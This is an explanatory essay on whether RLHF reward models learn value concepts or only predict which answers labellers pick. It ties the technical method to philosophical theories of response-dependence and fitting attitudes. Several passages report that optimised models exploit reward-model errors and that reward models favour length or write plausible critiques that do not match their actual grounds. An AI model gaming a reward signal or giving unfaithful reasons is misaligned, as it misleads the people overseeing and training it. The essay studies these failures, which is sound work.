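# Can Reward Models Learn Value Concepts, or Only Which Things People Call Good?

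## What a reward model is trained to do, and what it could be said to learn

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on human ratings or comparisons so that its scores predict which outputs people will prefer, then use those scores to train a second model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It did much to turn language models, which at first only continued text, into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions.

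The method is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. Most readers can pick the kinder of two replies, for example, even if they have no formula for kindness. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out the modern form of the idea for agents that act in an environment. A person compared short stretches of the agent's behaviour two at a time. A network learned to predict the person's choices while the agent learned to maximise the reward the network predicted.

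Reward models are trained on ratings or comparisons by people called labellers, who choose between answers partly on grounds of value, such as whether one is more honest or less cruel. A network that predicts these choices well will sort answers much as someone with the concepts of honesty and cruelty would, but this doesn't show that it has those concepts. However, many philosophers hold that value concepts are response-dependent, meaning that they are tied to human responses. If they are right, learning to predict those responses looks like a sensible way to acquire value concepts.

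### From a comparison to a score

Training starts with a prompt and two answers. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses the example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which two language models answered. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. A labeller reads both and picks one, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer go into the training set as one record.

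The network that learns from these records is usually a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Normally, its final layer converts the model's internal state into a prediction of the next word. To turn it into a reward model, developers usually add a small scoring layer that computes a single number from the internal state at the end of the answer, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* that developers start from a pretrained model because judging answers takes a broad command of language. The reward model does not have to form an idea of honesty from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, since the underlying model has already been trained on many sentences in which people call things honest or dishonest.

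A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects the scores to the choices. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.2. The gap is 1.1, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(-1.1)), or about 0.75.

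The training loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. If the labeller chose A, the loss is about 0.29, and if the labeller chose B, it is about 1.39. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the average loss. At a gap of 1.1, each choice of B lowers the gap three times as strongly as each choice of A raises it, so if three labellers in four choose A, the effects cancel and the gap stays the same.

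The resulting score is meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt, because only the gaps between those answers enter the loss. Adding ten to the score of every answer to the goldfish request would leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons don't establish whether the better poem is any good, or whether it is better than the best answer to some other request. The size of a gap also measures how reliably people pick A over B, not how much better A is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a large gap, while a grave moral difference produces none if labellers split evenly over it. Meta tried to account for strength of preference in its language model Llama 2 by using an extra margin for strongly preferred answers, but Lambert reports that the team dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

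*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known application, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If that disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, even a perfect predictor would match a given labeller's choice only about 84 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also state that these preferences were mostly those of their labellers and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

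### What happens to the score afterwards

Once trained, the reward model scores answers in place of the labeller. For InstructGPT, a second language model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept the second model from changing too much during this training, because optimizing too strongly for the score can produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The procedure worked well as judged by labellers, who preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

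Most of the InstructGPT comparisons covered answers written before the reinforcement learning stage, which is meant to change what the language model writes. The reward model therefore has to score answers unlike the ones it learned from. A difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on is called distribution shift, and the new cases are said to be out of distribution.

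*CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift in the field since 2022 towards generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before giving a verdict. Lambert describes these as tending to score lower on tests than models that output a single number, but that description is now out of date. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model that averaged 81.1 per cent over two benchmarks, against 79.1 for the best single-number model in their comparison. The single-number model still scored higher on RewardBench, but the generative model scored higher on RM-Bench, which was designed to catch reward models that style can sway.

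The other change is that the labels often come from models. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes earlier work in which a strong language model's verdicts replace human feedback entirely. For part of their data, Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each question in different roles, such as an academic or a business person. They then counted the answer written in the academic role as the one academic users preferred, without having any academics choose. A reward model trained this way learns about human responses indirectly, from another model's portrayal of them. Mixed arrangements are also common. For *RightDiff*, a large Qwen model wrote the practice evaluations, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the original preference label.

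### Concept, extension and intension

Asking whether any of this teaches a value concept requires a few distinctions from the philosophy of language, which are easier to see with water than with goodness. A concept is a way of thinking of a property. Its extension is the set of actual things it applies to, including things nobody has judged. The extension of "water" includes the sea, the contents of every kettle, and ice on planets no one will ever visit. A concept's intension is the rule that determines what it applies to in every possible situation, not only the actual one.

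"Water" and "stuff of the kind that fills Earth's oceans" have the same extension, because water fills the oceans. But if the oceans had been full of liquid methane, the longer phrase would have applied to methane, while "water", on the usual philosophical view, would still have applied only to water. So their intensions differ. On the same view, "water" and "H2O" have the same intension, because they apply to the same stuff in every possible situation. They are still different concepts, because someone can know what water is without knowing that it contains hydrogen.

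When people say a model "gets the extension right", they may mean that it is right on its training sample, on all actual cases, or on all possible cases. Strictly, the phrase means being right on all actual cases. A model that is right on all possible cases has the intension. A model that is right on its training sample may still be wrong on many actual cases. Suppose labellers choose between answers to factual questions. A reward model might end up following either of two simple rules.

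| Pair of answers | Where the case lies | Rule: prefer the more accurate answer | Rule: prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is long and accurate; B is short and wrong | Training sample | A | A |
| A is a one-line guess; B is a careful paragraph | Training sample | B | B |
| A is short and accurate; B is padded and contains an invented date | Actual, never labelled | A | B |
| A is a long, fluent falsehood from a model trained to raise its score; B is a plain correction | Actual, met only in later use | B | A |

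Neither rule makes a mistake on the first two rows, so the loss does not favour either. Which one the network learns will depend on other things, such as which pattern is easier to learn. Ordinary testing doesn't help much to distinguish them either. The usual measure of a reward model is the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. For several of their datasets, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the pairs and set aside 5 per cent for this purpose. Pairs held out this way tend to share the accidental patterns of the training pairs, so if length goes with accuracy in the training data, it will in the test data too.

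Collecting more pairs like those in the last two rows would rule out the length rule, but other rules would still fit the larger sample, and some results suggest that more data alone may not identify the right one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied agents that act over several steps. Research in this area usually assumes that people tend to prefer the stretch of behaviour with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, even infinitely many comparisons may not identify a reward function that recommends the same behaviour as the one behind the choices. This can happen even when the labeller never makes a mistake, because error-free choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, and an agent needs those distances to weigh a safe option against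 a gamble. The problem went away when the researchers assumed instead that people judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available. What a reward model can learn from comparisons therefore depends on how people's values produce their choices, which the comparisons alone do not show.

Two rules can also give the same results in every actual case but different results in possible ones. If a panel of fact-checkers happened never to make an error, "prefer the more accurate answer" and "prefer the answer this panel would pick" would pick out the same answer from every actual pair. They would pick out different answers to some questions if the panel had learned its geography from a faulty atlas. Researchers can test a reward model on imagined cases as well as real ones, because it scores texts, and a text can describe a situation that never happened.

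### Three candidate answers

The question is what a reward model has learned when its scores fit the labellers' choices. Technical researchers seldom frame the question this way. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them. The first figure is approximate because the reviewers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value.

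The most generous answer is that the reward model learns the value concept itself. One finding that points this way comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who reported that InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. They took this as a sign that their models could "generalize the notion" of following instructions. But this evidence concerns InstructGPT, not the reward model used to train it, and GPT-3 could already do such tasks with more careful prompting. The finding does show that feedback on one kind of case can carry over to another, but it doesn't show what carried over. Following instructions is also a simpler concept than fairness or cruelty.

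Alternatively, the model may match only the concept's extension. It would rank every actual pair correctly, labelled or not, but by using something other than the concept, just as a device could find all the world's water with a test that would have picked out methane if the oceans had been different. Such a model would lack the concepts that guided the people it learned from. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out the meaning of the concepts behind them. If two labellers choose A, one because it is honest and the other because it is tactful, the training set will contain the same entry for both.

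The model may also have learned something else that happens to coincide with the value concept in training. The length rule in the table is a realistic example. Chen and colleagues warn that a generative reward model rewarded only for correct verdicts will learn to predict the label from length and formatting, and will then write plausible criteria to match. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for correct verdicts with faulty reasons. In one example, the model compared two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. It chose the right one, but praised its structure and said both answers were factually correct, whereas the human critic had chosen it because the other contained historical errors. Correct verdicts with flawed critiques occurred at a rate of 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet,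 two models from 2025. The mismatch was extremely rare in mathematics, since a wrong derivation hardly ever gives the right number, while a guess between two answers is right half the time.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these rates. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as sound if it resembled the human one, so a good reason that the human critic had not thought of would count as a flaw. A model's written critique may also differ from the process that produced its verdict. Still, the French Revolution case is hard to explain away, because a model that overlooks factual errors did not choose the better answer for its accuracy.

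The "something else" need not be as crude as length. The loss most directly favours predicting whatever these labellers choose, including their mistakes. Where labellers prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth, a model that scores by accuracy has a higher training loss than one that predicts their choices. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, accordingly treat the reward model as a target for optimisation and decline to call it an accurate representation of human values. That seems plainly right for a concept like accuracy, because agreement among labellers doesn't make a date correct. It is less clear for kindness or offensiveness, where how people respond may be part of what the concept is about. A model that predicts responses might then be much closer to the concept than one that detects length, depending on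 whose responses count and under what conditions.

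## Response-dependent concepts and how to test for them

Colour is the standard example of response-dependence. Philosophers have long distinguished qualities that a thing seems to have regardless of who is looking, such as shape and solidity, from qualities that seem to involve an observer, such as colour and taste. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* credits John Locke with naming the first kind primary and the second kind secondary. Locke thought of a secondary quality as a power to produce sensory experiences in us. On this view, a ripe tomato is red because it has the power to look a certain way to people. It keeps that power in a dark cupboard, just as a glass is fragile even if it never falls.

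Philosophers have extended the idea well beyond the senses, using a general form:

x is F if and only if suitable subjects would have response R to x in suitable conditions.

A biconditional is a statement of the form "p if and only if q". One for "red" is that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in conditions that include decent light. Wright's 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* considers the biconditional that a thing is funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse normal people in normal circumstances. For kindness, the response might be approval from people who know what was done and how it affected everyone involved.

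These concepts depend on how suitable people would respond. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, contrasts them with concepts that depend on how people actually respond. For example, a song is popular in a town only if many people there like it, and in some games a goal counts if the referee calls it, even if the referee took a bribe and knows better. But something can be red even if nobody has ever looked at it. If "kind" works like "red", a labeller's choice is only evidence of how suitable people would respond, and doesn't make one answer kinder in the way a referee's call makes a goal. It is poor evidence if the labeller was tired or misread the prompt.

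### Johnston's a priori requirement

A true biconditional between a concept and people's responses is not enough to make the concept response-dependent. Suppose air contained hydrogen sulphide exactly when people with a normal sense of smell would notice an odour of rotten eggs. Hydrogen sulphide would still be a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, and chemists would have to discover its link to what people smell.

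Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989). *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit, 2005) explains that Johnston meant it for concepts whose biconditional is a priori, meaning that people can know it without observation or experiment. Someone who understands "red" can plausibly work out that red things are the ones that would look red to normal people in good light. Nobody could work out the rotten-egg biconditional just from understanding "hydrogen sulphide".

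Because of this requirement, a response-dependent theory doesn't give any particular group of reward-model labellers authority over what is helpful. For example, nobody could know by reflecting on helpfulness that an answer is helpful if and only if the InstructGPT contractors would choose it. If that were true, it would be a discovery about the contractors. Someone still has to show that the labellers are suitable subjects working in suitable conditions.

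### How Lewis, Smith and Pettit fill in the formula

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted in 1999) starts from the idea that values are the things we would value if conditions were ideal. Lewis notes that this leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. On the first question, he says that to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away desires them without valuing them. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means vividly picturing what it would be like. Lewis calls the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. But opinions about value can still be false, since people often form them about things they have never properly imagined.

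Michael Smith's paper argues that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, there is something to be said for doing so. Smith defends the appeal to reason by comparing morality with local loyalties. A citizen of Leningrad who loves the city need not think a Berliner mistaken for loving Berlin. But we do think that someone who cares nothing for justice is mistaken, and Smith argues that this makes sense only if we take reason to require everyone to care about it. Lewis dismissed talk of "rational necessity" as juggling with terms. Smith allows that there may be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, his analysis of the concept could still be correct, but every judgement that an act is right would be false.

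A labeller's choice of answer A shows, at most, what one person preferred after reading two texts. On Lewis's theory, whether A is better depends on what that person would want to want after imagining both options vividly, and on Smith's, it depends on what anyone would want after reasoning correctly. A network could therefore predict labellers' choices very well and still be a poor guide to value on either theory.

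Pettit defends a different kind of theory, in which responses explain what a word refers to. People learn "red" from examples, relying on how things look. They also want to refer to the same property as each other, so when they disagree about a colour they look for a cause, such as dim light or tinted glasses, and discount the judgements it affected. Normal conditions are the ones this practice does not rule out. "Red" then refers to whatever property makes things look red in those conditions, which may be purely physical, such as the proportion of light a surface reflects at each wavelength. People can take part in this practice without knowing any biconditional. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks theorists extract the biconditional from what ordinary speakers do.

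### Response-dependent concepts and response-dependent properties

On Pettit's theory, the concept of red is response-dependent even if the property of being red is not, since people can think of one property in several ways, as they do with water and H2O. Writers disagree about whether response-dependence applies to concepts or properties. Richard Holton holds that it applies only to concepts. Johnston began with concepts, but by 1998 was defining response-dependent properties. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) describes a response-dependent account as one that identifies an attribute, such as redness or wrongness, with a disposition to produce a response. In *Response-Dependence*, Yates (2008) thinks that most writers who speak of concepts are really trying to distinguish between properties, and treats Pettit as the exception.

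Whether reward models can learn value concepts may depend on whether response-dependence is a claim about properties or about concepts. Suppose the property of being kind is a disposition to win approval from informed and attentive people. A network that reliably detected this disposition would be detecting kindness itself. It might still lack the concept of kindness, just as litmus paper detects acidity without having the concept of acid.

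Now suppose that Pettit's theory fits kindness. Kindness is then some ordinary feature of how people treat one another, and our approval only helps to determine which feature the word refers to. A network could learn to detect that feature and, once trained, make no use of facts about approval, just as an instrument can measure reflected light without seeing colours. On either view, the network can find the property more easily than it can acquire the concept, because it can find the property in a way quite unlike ours.

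### The Euthyphro contrast

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, but they disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks the act is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious. More evidence that the gods love all the pious acts and no others wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both men already accept that.

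Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast and restates it in terms of a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to. Euthyphro thinks the gods' responses determine the extension of "pious", while Socrates thinks they only track it. Most people find Euthyphro's view natural for "fashionable" and Socrates's natural for "square", since a tile that looks square to everyone who examines it carefully looks that way because it is square.

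The wording of a biconditional can leave it unclear whether our responses determine the facts or reflect them. Wright's lecture, which credits Johnston with the point, gives two readings of the claim that a thing is red if and only if normal observers would see it as red in normal circumstances. On the first, "normal" is statistical, and normal observers see the way most of us do most of the time. If the claim is a priori on this reading, our responses make things red. On the second, a normal observer is one whose ability to detect red is working properly. The claim is a priori on this reading too, but it presupposes that red is there to be detected, and the observers' responses only reflect it.

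### Wright's test

Wright developed this contrast into a test of which order holds for a given concept. He takes the relevant response to be the judgement that x is F, because he thinks reactions such as nausea or amusement are too simple for topics like morality and meaning. For colour, this gives the formula that x is red if and only if a suitable subject would judge it red in good conditions.

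One problem with this formula, which Johnston pointed out, is that creating the conditions for a judgement can change the thing being judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its colour, someone has to turn on the light, which makes the chameleon turn green to match the carpet. The chameleon is red in the dark, but a suitable subject in good conditions would judge it green, so the biconditional is false. Values can raise the same problem. For example, a letter may stop being confidential when a panel opens it to judge whether it is confidential.

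Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front:

If conditions are suitable, then (x is red if and only if the subject judges that x is red).

This "provisional equation" compares the judgement with the colour the chameleon has when the light is on. It doesn't apply to the chameleon in the dark, so the counterexample disappears, but it also no longer covers things that nobody is in a position to judge. Wright then asks whether it meets four conditions.

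The equation must be knowable a priori. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of course notes, gives a reason for this. If only experience could show that our best judgements about F match the facts, we could conceive of a case in which they don't match. We would then be thinking of something other than our judgements as determining which things are F.

Red passes, according to Wright, because anyone who has the concept can see that careful observers in good light will judge red things red. Square fails because people can check for squareness by measuring sides and angles, and measurement takes priority over looks. We learn from experience that tiles that look square to careful observers also measure as square. If our eyes stretched everything slightly from top to bottom, tiles that looked square would not measure as square, and we would trust the ruler and say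 that people had misjudged the tiles.

The *substantiality* condition requires the suitable conditions to be more than "whatever conditions make people right". Yates shows that otherwise even "square" would pass the first condition. If suitable subjects are people who can identify shapes correctly by sight, and suitable conditions are those in which sight gives the correct answer, then it is a priori that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to those subjects in those conditions. A similar definition can be given for any concept. For example, a number is prime if and only if people who can't go wrong about primes would judge it prime, but this doesn't mean that arithmetic depends on us.

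Wright therefore describes the conditions for judging colour in terms anyone can check without first knowing the object's colour. The light should be like that outdoors, away from shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day, and the observer should be attentive and have normal eyesight. An account of value likewise needs to describe its judges without assuming which value judgements are right. Describing them as "people of good judgement" is circular if good judgement just means being right about value. Developers face a practical version of this problem when they choose labellers. If a company keeps only the labellers whose verdicts match its own, their agreement is no evidence that the company was right.

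Under *independence*, the description of the judging conditions must not assume facts about whether things are F. One good look is usually enough to judge colour. To judge the shape of a solid object, a person has to look from several sides, and the object must keep its shape while they do. Requiring this assumes that the object has a shape before anyone has judged it. Wright considers having several observers look from different sides at once and pool their reports. This may satisfy independence, but "square" still fails the *a priority* condition, because measuring with a ruler can show that the pooled verdict is wrong.

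The *extremal condition* requires that there be no better explanation of why the concept passes the other three conditions than that our best judgements determine what it applies to. Wright's example of a concept that fails is pain. If a person has the necessary concepts, she is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. This equation seems to be a priori, its conditions are not trivial, and they don't assume that she is in pain. But her judgement doesn't put her in pain. The equation holds because people are directly aware of their own pain and so don't get it wrong. Wright finds no rival explanation of this kind for red, and concludes that our best judgements determine which things are red.

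Relaxing the test is risky, as Wright's own treatment of intention shows. The equation "an attentive person intends to do something if and only if she believes she does" fails when people deceive themselves about their intentions. Excluding self-deception looks like a whatever-it-takes condition. According to the course notes, Wright therefore leaves it out and makes the weaker claim that we are justified in believing any single instance of the equation without evidence. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues that Wright's defence of his claim about intention would make shape judgement-dependent as well. That would be a serious flaw, because the test is meant to classify colour as judgement-dependent and shape as not. Anyone who loosens the conditions so that value concepts pass should check that "square" still fails.

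Wright's equation covers every suitable subject, so it cannot hold if suitable subjects disagree. Suppose two labellers both meet its conditions, and one judges that A is better than B while the other denies it. The equation then implies that A both is and is not better. The InstructGPT contractors often disagreed in this way. If they were all judging the same thing, then either they made many of their judgements in unsuitable conditions or "better" is not judgement-dependent in Wright's sense. A formula that referred to a majority of suitable subjects would avoid the contradiction, but its defender would have to explain why the majority's judgement determines what is better.

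Johnston raised the other difficulty. To judge that an answer is honest, a person must already have a concept of honesty, and that concept must already apply to some answers and not to others, so it is hard to see how such judgements could settle which answers are honest. Reactions such as amusement don't raise this problem, because people can be amused without having the concept of the funny. So it matters what developers ask. People asked "Which answer do you like more?" can simply react, but people asked "Which answer is more honest?" have to apply the concept the network is supposed to learn.

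### The missing explanation argument

Johnston came to think that few of our ordinary concepts are response-dependent in the dispositional sense, partly because of an argument of his own. The thought behind it is that if being red just is being disposed to look red, then being red can't explain why things look red. Yates sets it out for the view that the concept of red is the concept of a disposition to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. In outline:

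1. If that view is correct, then it is a priori and necessary that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
2. Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red.
3. If two statements are equivalent a priori and necessarily, then replacing one with the other in a true empirical explanation cannot produce a "because" statement that is a priori false.
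4. Replacing "they are red" in premise 2 gives the statement that some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. This is a priori false, since nothing explains itself.

Johnston resolves the conflict by rejecting the view of the concept. He keeps premise 2 because he thinks we can see redness only if it explains how things look. We could still discover that the *property* of being red is a disposition, just as we discovered that water is H2O.

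The same argument applies to value. People say they approved of an act because it was kind, or chose an answer because it was honest. If being kind is nothing more than being disposed to win approval, the first explanation seems to reduce to the claim that people approved of the act because they were disposed to approve of it. This also matters to developers who collect comparisons, since they hope labellers choose honest answers for their honesty.

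In the main reply, Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit argue that premise 2 is ambiguous. Asking why a glass is fragile is different from asking why it broke. Its molecular structure explains its fragility, and its fragility helps to explain why it broke when it fell. In the same way, "it looks red because it is disposed to look red" can be informative, since it rules out a trick of the light. Menzies and Pettit argue that our ability to see colours requires only this kind of explanation, which a dispositional account can provide. Johnston answered that it requires a stronger kind, in which redness explains why the thing has the disposition at all.

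Yates also doubts the reply because dispositions may not cause anything. If a thing with the disposition to look red must look red whenever conditions are right, then having the disposition and looking red may not be distinct enough for one to cause the other. In that case, redness would not make tomatoes look red to us, and we might be projecting it onto them. Alexander Miller instead attacked premise 3, arguing that the biconditional was never meant to state that the two concepts are the same. Yates thinks this fails because it is hard to see how the biconditional could be a priori unless the concepts were the same.

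The reply from Menzies and Pettit seems less satisfying for kindness than for colour. Saying that an act won approval because it was disposed to win approval does show that the approval was not an accident. But people who say they approved because the act was kind usually mean to point to something about the act, such as the trouble someone took over a stranger. Pettit's own theory allows for this, because it treats the property as something in the object that causes the response. For other concepts the problem hardly arises. The course notes suggest that "it nauseated him because it was nauseating" was never a real causal explanation, so an account of "nauseating" in terms of responses would not lose one. "Annoying" may be similar, but "honest" seems much more like "red" in this respect.

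### What agreement with labellers leaves open

Suppose two networks are trained on photographs of tiles, one to predict whether people will call a tile red and the other whether they will call it square. Both are right 99 times in 100 on new photographs. Someone with a ruler can show that the people who called a particular tile square were wrong about its shape, and that the second network was wrong with them. If Wright is right about colour, no instrument can show in the same way that careful observers in good light are wrong about whether a tile is red. The accuracy figures are the same despite this difference, because they measure only how well the networks' outputs match people's responses, not whether those responses determine the facts or track them.

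Likewise, we cannot tell from a reward model's accuracy whether people's responses determine what is kind or only track it. Suppose the model's scores match labellers' choices about kindness on every pair tested. If the responses of suitable people in suitable conditions determine what is kind, and the labellers meet that description, the model has nothing further to get right on those pairs. If their choices only track kindness, they could all be wrong about some of those pairs, and the model would have learned to repeat the mistake. More comparisons of the same kind would not help settle which is true, just as Socrates and Euthyphro could not have settled their dispute by finding more acts that the gods love. It is also unclear whether moral concepts belong with "red" or with "square", since Wright puts moral values in neither class and John McDowell thinks a valuable thing merits our response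 rather than merely producing it, as a red thing does.

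## Responses a thing produces and responses it deserves

McDowell developed this view in reply to J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that objective values don't exist. Mackie thought that an objective value would have to attract anyone who became aware of it, whatever else that person wanted, as if "to-be-pursuedness" were built into it. Shape and weight aren't like this, since someone can know exactly how heavy a stone is and not care. Mackie concluded that objective values would be too strange to exist. Philosophers call this the argument from queerness.

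McDowell replied in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985) that Mackie had compared values with the wrong kind of quality. If values had to be like shape, which exists independently of human sensibility, their pull on us would be mysterious. Colours are a better model, because they involve how things look to us but also belong to the things themselves. Similarly, an act could really be kind even though we can understand kindness only through feelings such as gratitude and admiration.

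McDowell then argues that a red thing produces a response, while a valuable thing deserves its response whether or not anyone has it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives humour as an example. To call a joke funny is to endorse being amused by it, which is different from predicting that people will be amused. A comedian who says "they'll laugh at this" is wrong if the room stays silent. If the comedian says "this is funny", the silence is some evidence against the claim, but the audience may have missed the point.

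A reward model predicts the responses a thing produces in people. On McDowell's view, it could predict perfectly what people approve of and still be wrong about what deserves approval.

### López de Sa's dilemma

The comparison with colour ties values to "our" responses, which can be read in two ways. On the rigid reading, the responses we actually have now fix what is good, even in imagined situations where people respond differently. On the flexible reading, the responses people have in each situation fix what is good there. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell's view faces problems on both readings.

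The argument depends on a link between value and motivation. López de Sa's *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (2006) treats it as a necessary truth, knowable a priori, that we would want any good thing if we reflected on it in the right way, leaving aside weakness of will and the like. This is meant to capture what was reasonable in Mackie's idea of to-be-pursuedness. We can imagine that people had turned out to enjoy humiliating one another, and that no amount of reflection would change this.

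On the rigid reading, kindness is still good in that situation because we, as we actually are, would value it, which suits a realist. But the people there don't desire kindness even after reflection, so the link between value and desire isn't necessary, and McDowell hasn't explained the feature Mackie found puzzling. On the flexible reading, the link is necessary, but only because kindness stops being good once people stop valuing it. Few realists would accept that, though López de Sa does. He admits that the case against realism rests on intuitions that a determined realist can reject.

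McDowell's *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006) defends the rigid reading. McDowell argues that Mackie was discussing the idea that values would motivate people who recognise them, because they see reason to desire the valuable thing, and not the "crazy idea" that values would motivate people who are blind to them. "We as we are" therefore has to include our capacity to recognise value, both in the account of what is good and in the claim about motivation. The people who enjoy humiliation lack this capacity, so they are not a counterexample to either. McDowell adds that human eyes might not have been sensitive to differences in wavelength, and nobody thinks this possibility makes colours unreal.

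This seems to answer the dilemma as López de Sa poses it. McDowell also says that the rigid reading must not imply that we already have everything right about value, since our understanding is "a work in progress". Fixing value by our present capacities therefore differs from fixing it by our present verdicts, which may be wrong by the standards those capacities let us apply. The weak point is McDowell's description of the capacities as "whatever capacities are needed" to respond rationally to value, which sounds like the "whatever it takes" clauses that Wright's test excludes.

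### Who counts as a morally suitable judge

Wright had tried the test on a moral concept in 1988, using the judgement that a remark by someone called Jones was "culpably insensitive". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright requires the judge to examine Jones's motives, the consequences of the remark and what Jones could have foreseen. The judge must also make no mistake of logic or non-moral fact, consider everything morally relevant, pay full attention and have no doubt about having done all this.

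Someone who thinks grieving people need toughening up could investigate a remark to a widow very carefully and still find nothing wrong with it. So Wright adds that the judge must be morally suitable, which means having the right moral principles, intuitions or sentiments.

With this addition, the concept fails two of Wright's four conditions. It fails independence because we can't decide who has the right principles without already having a view about which acts are wrong, and the judge's verdicts were supposed to settle that. It fails substantiality because a judge who has all the right principles and sentiments and makes no other mistakes is more or less guaranteed to be right. Removing the addition doesn't help, because the careful judge with harsh principles would then qualify, and nobody could know a priori that such a judge's verdicts are correct.

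An optician can check whether someone has normal eyesight and so is a suitable judge of colour. But sharing most people's moral sentiments doesn't guarantee that someone is a suitable judge of morality, because most people in a society may have bad ones. Whether a judge qualifies is, in Wright's words, "irreducibly, a moral question". Wright doesn't conclude from this that moral values are like shape. Shape interacts with an object's other qualities and with our senses, which helps to explain how we come to know about it, and Wright sees no comparable explanation for moral value.

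Patkowski (2014), in *Does McDowell's Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?*, replies that McDowell would happily accept the circle. McDowell made the comparison with colour only to show that a quality can depend on human sensibility and still be real. On his view, people work out what merits admiration by arguing about it and drawing on other values, and neither the values nor the responses come first. The reply looks right as a defence of McDowell, but it concedes that nobody can describe the suitable judges in neutral terms and then simply record what they say, and this is what matters for training.

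Jonathan Dancy doubts that merit adds anything. He argues that it makes no sense to say a thing merits a response it would never get even in ideal circumstances, so "merited" must mean "elicited in ideal circumstances". Patkowski answers that this is true only if ideal circumstances are defined as those in which things get the responses they merit. If they are specified independently, as in Lewis's appeal to vivid imagination, people in them could still respond wrongly. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, reads McDowell as combining the two ideas, so that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate people. Cuneo rejects this view and thinks moral realists should treat moral qualities as primary qualities, like shape.

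### Reasons of the wrong kind

If value is what merits a favourable response, not every reason for or against responding favourably to a thing bears on its value, because some reasons have nothing to do with whether the thing deserves the response. Suppose a joke is very funny and also cruel to someone in the room. The cruelty is a good reason not to laugh, but it doesn't follow that the joke isn't funny. Conversely, if a demon will torture you unless you prefer a saucer of mud to anything else on the table, you have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, even though it is worthless.

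Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *The Strike of the Demon*, call this the "Wrong Kind of Reasons" problem. One response is that value depends on whether an attitude is fitting, and that threats have no bearing on fit. Nye, in *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, points out that this response needs a further account of what separates considerations that bear on fit from those that don't. Another response, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*, is that the demon gives you a reason to try to desire the mud but no reason to desire it.

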